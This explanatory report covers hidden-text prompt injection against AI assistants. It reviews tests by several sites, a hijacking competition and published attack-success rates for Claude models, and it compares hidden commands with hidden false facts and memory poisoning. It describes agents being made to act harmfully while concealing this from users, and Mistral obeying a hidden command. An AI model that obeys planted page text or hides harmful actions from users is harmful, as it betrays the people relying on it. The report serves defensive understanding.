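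Both testers have a commercial interest in the subject. Search Engine World began its test after a client asked a question, and OtterlyAI recommends its own monitoring tools in the article. This interest gives them a reason to make AI answers look unreliable, but less reason to falsely report that Mistral obeyed or that every platform resisted. The small number of runs is a bigger problem than the bias.

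### Have models outgrown hidden prompts?

A 2025 Search Engine Land article argued that models no longer obey hidden commands and now treat them as ordinary words. It describes real defences, such as spotlighting in Microsoft's Azure service, which encodes a document in Base64 before the model reads it so that the model treats the contents as less trustworthy than the user's request. But the article's only test of its own used a single web page, with a hidden instruction to print "cabbage" five million times. ChatGPT and Perplexity ignored the instruction, which is weak evidence for the article's claim because the instruction is absurd and begins with the best-known phrase in prompt injection.

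Mistral's answer in June 2026 shows that the claim doesn't hold in general, and the competition study shows this on a larger scale. In the competition, 464 people made over 271,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. To succeed, an attacker had to make the agent do something harmful and conceal it from the user. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%.

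The best models have improved quickly since then. Most of the published figures are for Anthropic's Claude models, in tests by Anthropic or the security company Gray Swan:

| Model | Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan's earlier test | 4.7% after 1 attempt, 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding, single attempts | 7.03% before safeguards, 2.09% after |
| Opus 4.8 | Browser | About 31% before safeguards |
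| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's newer test, 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan's newer test, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | 0% |

The Opus 4.5 figures are from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. VentureBeat reported the coding and browser results for Opus 4.8 in June 2026, and The Decoder reported the rest. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) called Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model so far on an external test of indirect prompt injection.

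The two results from Gray Swan's newer test are the safest to compare, and they show attacks succeeding less than half as often. The drop in the browser from 31% to zero is larger but harder to interpret, because the 31% is for the model before safeguards, while the zero is for Opus 5 in Anthropic's own software, which may include them. The zero also doesn't prove immunity, since even if attacks worked 2% of the time, a test of 129 scenarios would record no successes about 7% of the time.

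Against Opus 4.5, attackers who made 100 attempts succeeded at least once 63% of the time, 13 times the rate for a single attempt. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have been about 99%, so the model evidently resisted some attacks however often the attacker tried.

These tests are in some ways harder on a model than an ordinary web page is. Attackers in the competition could see the whole conversation and adjust their wording, whereas someone who hides a sentence on a page usually can't see how the model responds, though they can try the wording on the same product first. The results also apply to the particular models tested, and a product may use a smaller model to read pages, as Claude Code's fetch tool does.

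Other evidence from 2026 is mixed. Saxton's agents followed none of the four instructions that reached them. Lawyers who tested hidden text in court documents found that some models flagged it and others didn't, according to Techdirt. In October, five security experts said in *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA* (Boero, 2026) that even the best models couldn't yet fend off such attacks. They were right if they meant that no model blocks every attack, and OpenAI admitted as much when it said the problem might never be fully solved. But by late 2026 an obvious hidden command was unlikely to work on the strongest models and more likely to make them warn the user.

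### False facts and commands

Hidden false facts probably work better than hidden commands on current models, though nobody has published a large direct comparison. In The Guardian's 2024 test, both worked, and the command seems to have been at least as effective as the false facts. Since then, developers have trained models and built filters to resist commands. False facts are harder for these defences to detect, because an assistant that summarises a page is supposed to repeat the page's claims.

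OtterlyAI's results fit this explanation. Copilot read the description in white text when it was alone on the page, but refused to load the same page once it also contained a command, so it no longer read the description either. Reading back the description was an easy test, though, because it wasn't false and the page had no visible text to contradict it.

Search Engine World's page offers a rougher comparison. All eight assistants that answered from the page repeated its false battery claim, four of them as fact. Only Mistral obeyed the hidden command. Gemini, Qwen and ERNIE repeated the claim as fact but didn't follow the command. However, the claim was visible while the command was off-screen, so an extractor that dropped off-screen text would have produced the same pattern.

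A model can resist a false fact by checking it against other information. This is fairly easy on the example page, because the visible and hidden closing times differ, and a careful assistant would tell the user about the contradiction. There would be no contradiction to notice if the hidden sentence covered something the visible page doesn't mention, such as holiday hours. The assistants that doubted the battery claim did so because it was anonymous and unsupported, but an attacker could make up a source.

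A false fact also usually does less damage than a successful command, because it can't by itself make an agent send an email or delete a file. But if the assistant has a memory, the false fact can affect later answers too. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* reports a warning from the security company Forcepoint that an agent may save hidden web text as a fact and rely on it weeks later in an unrelated task. By then the page may be gone, and the user has no reason to connect the answer with it.
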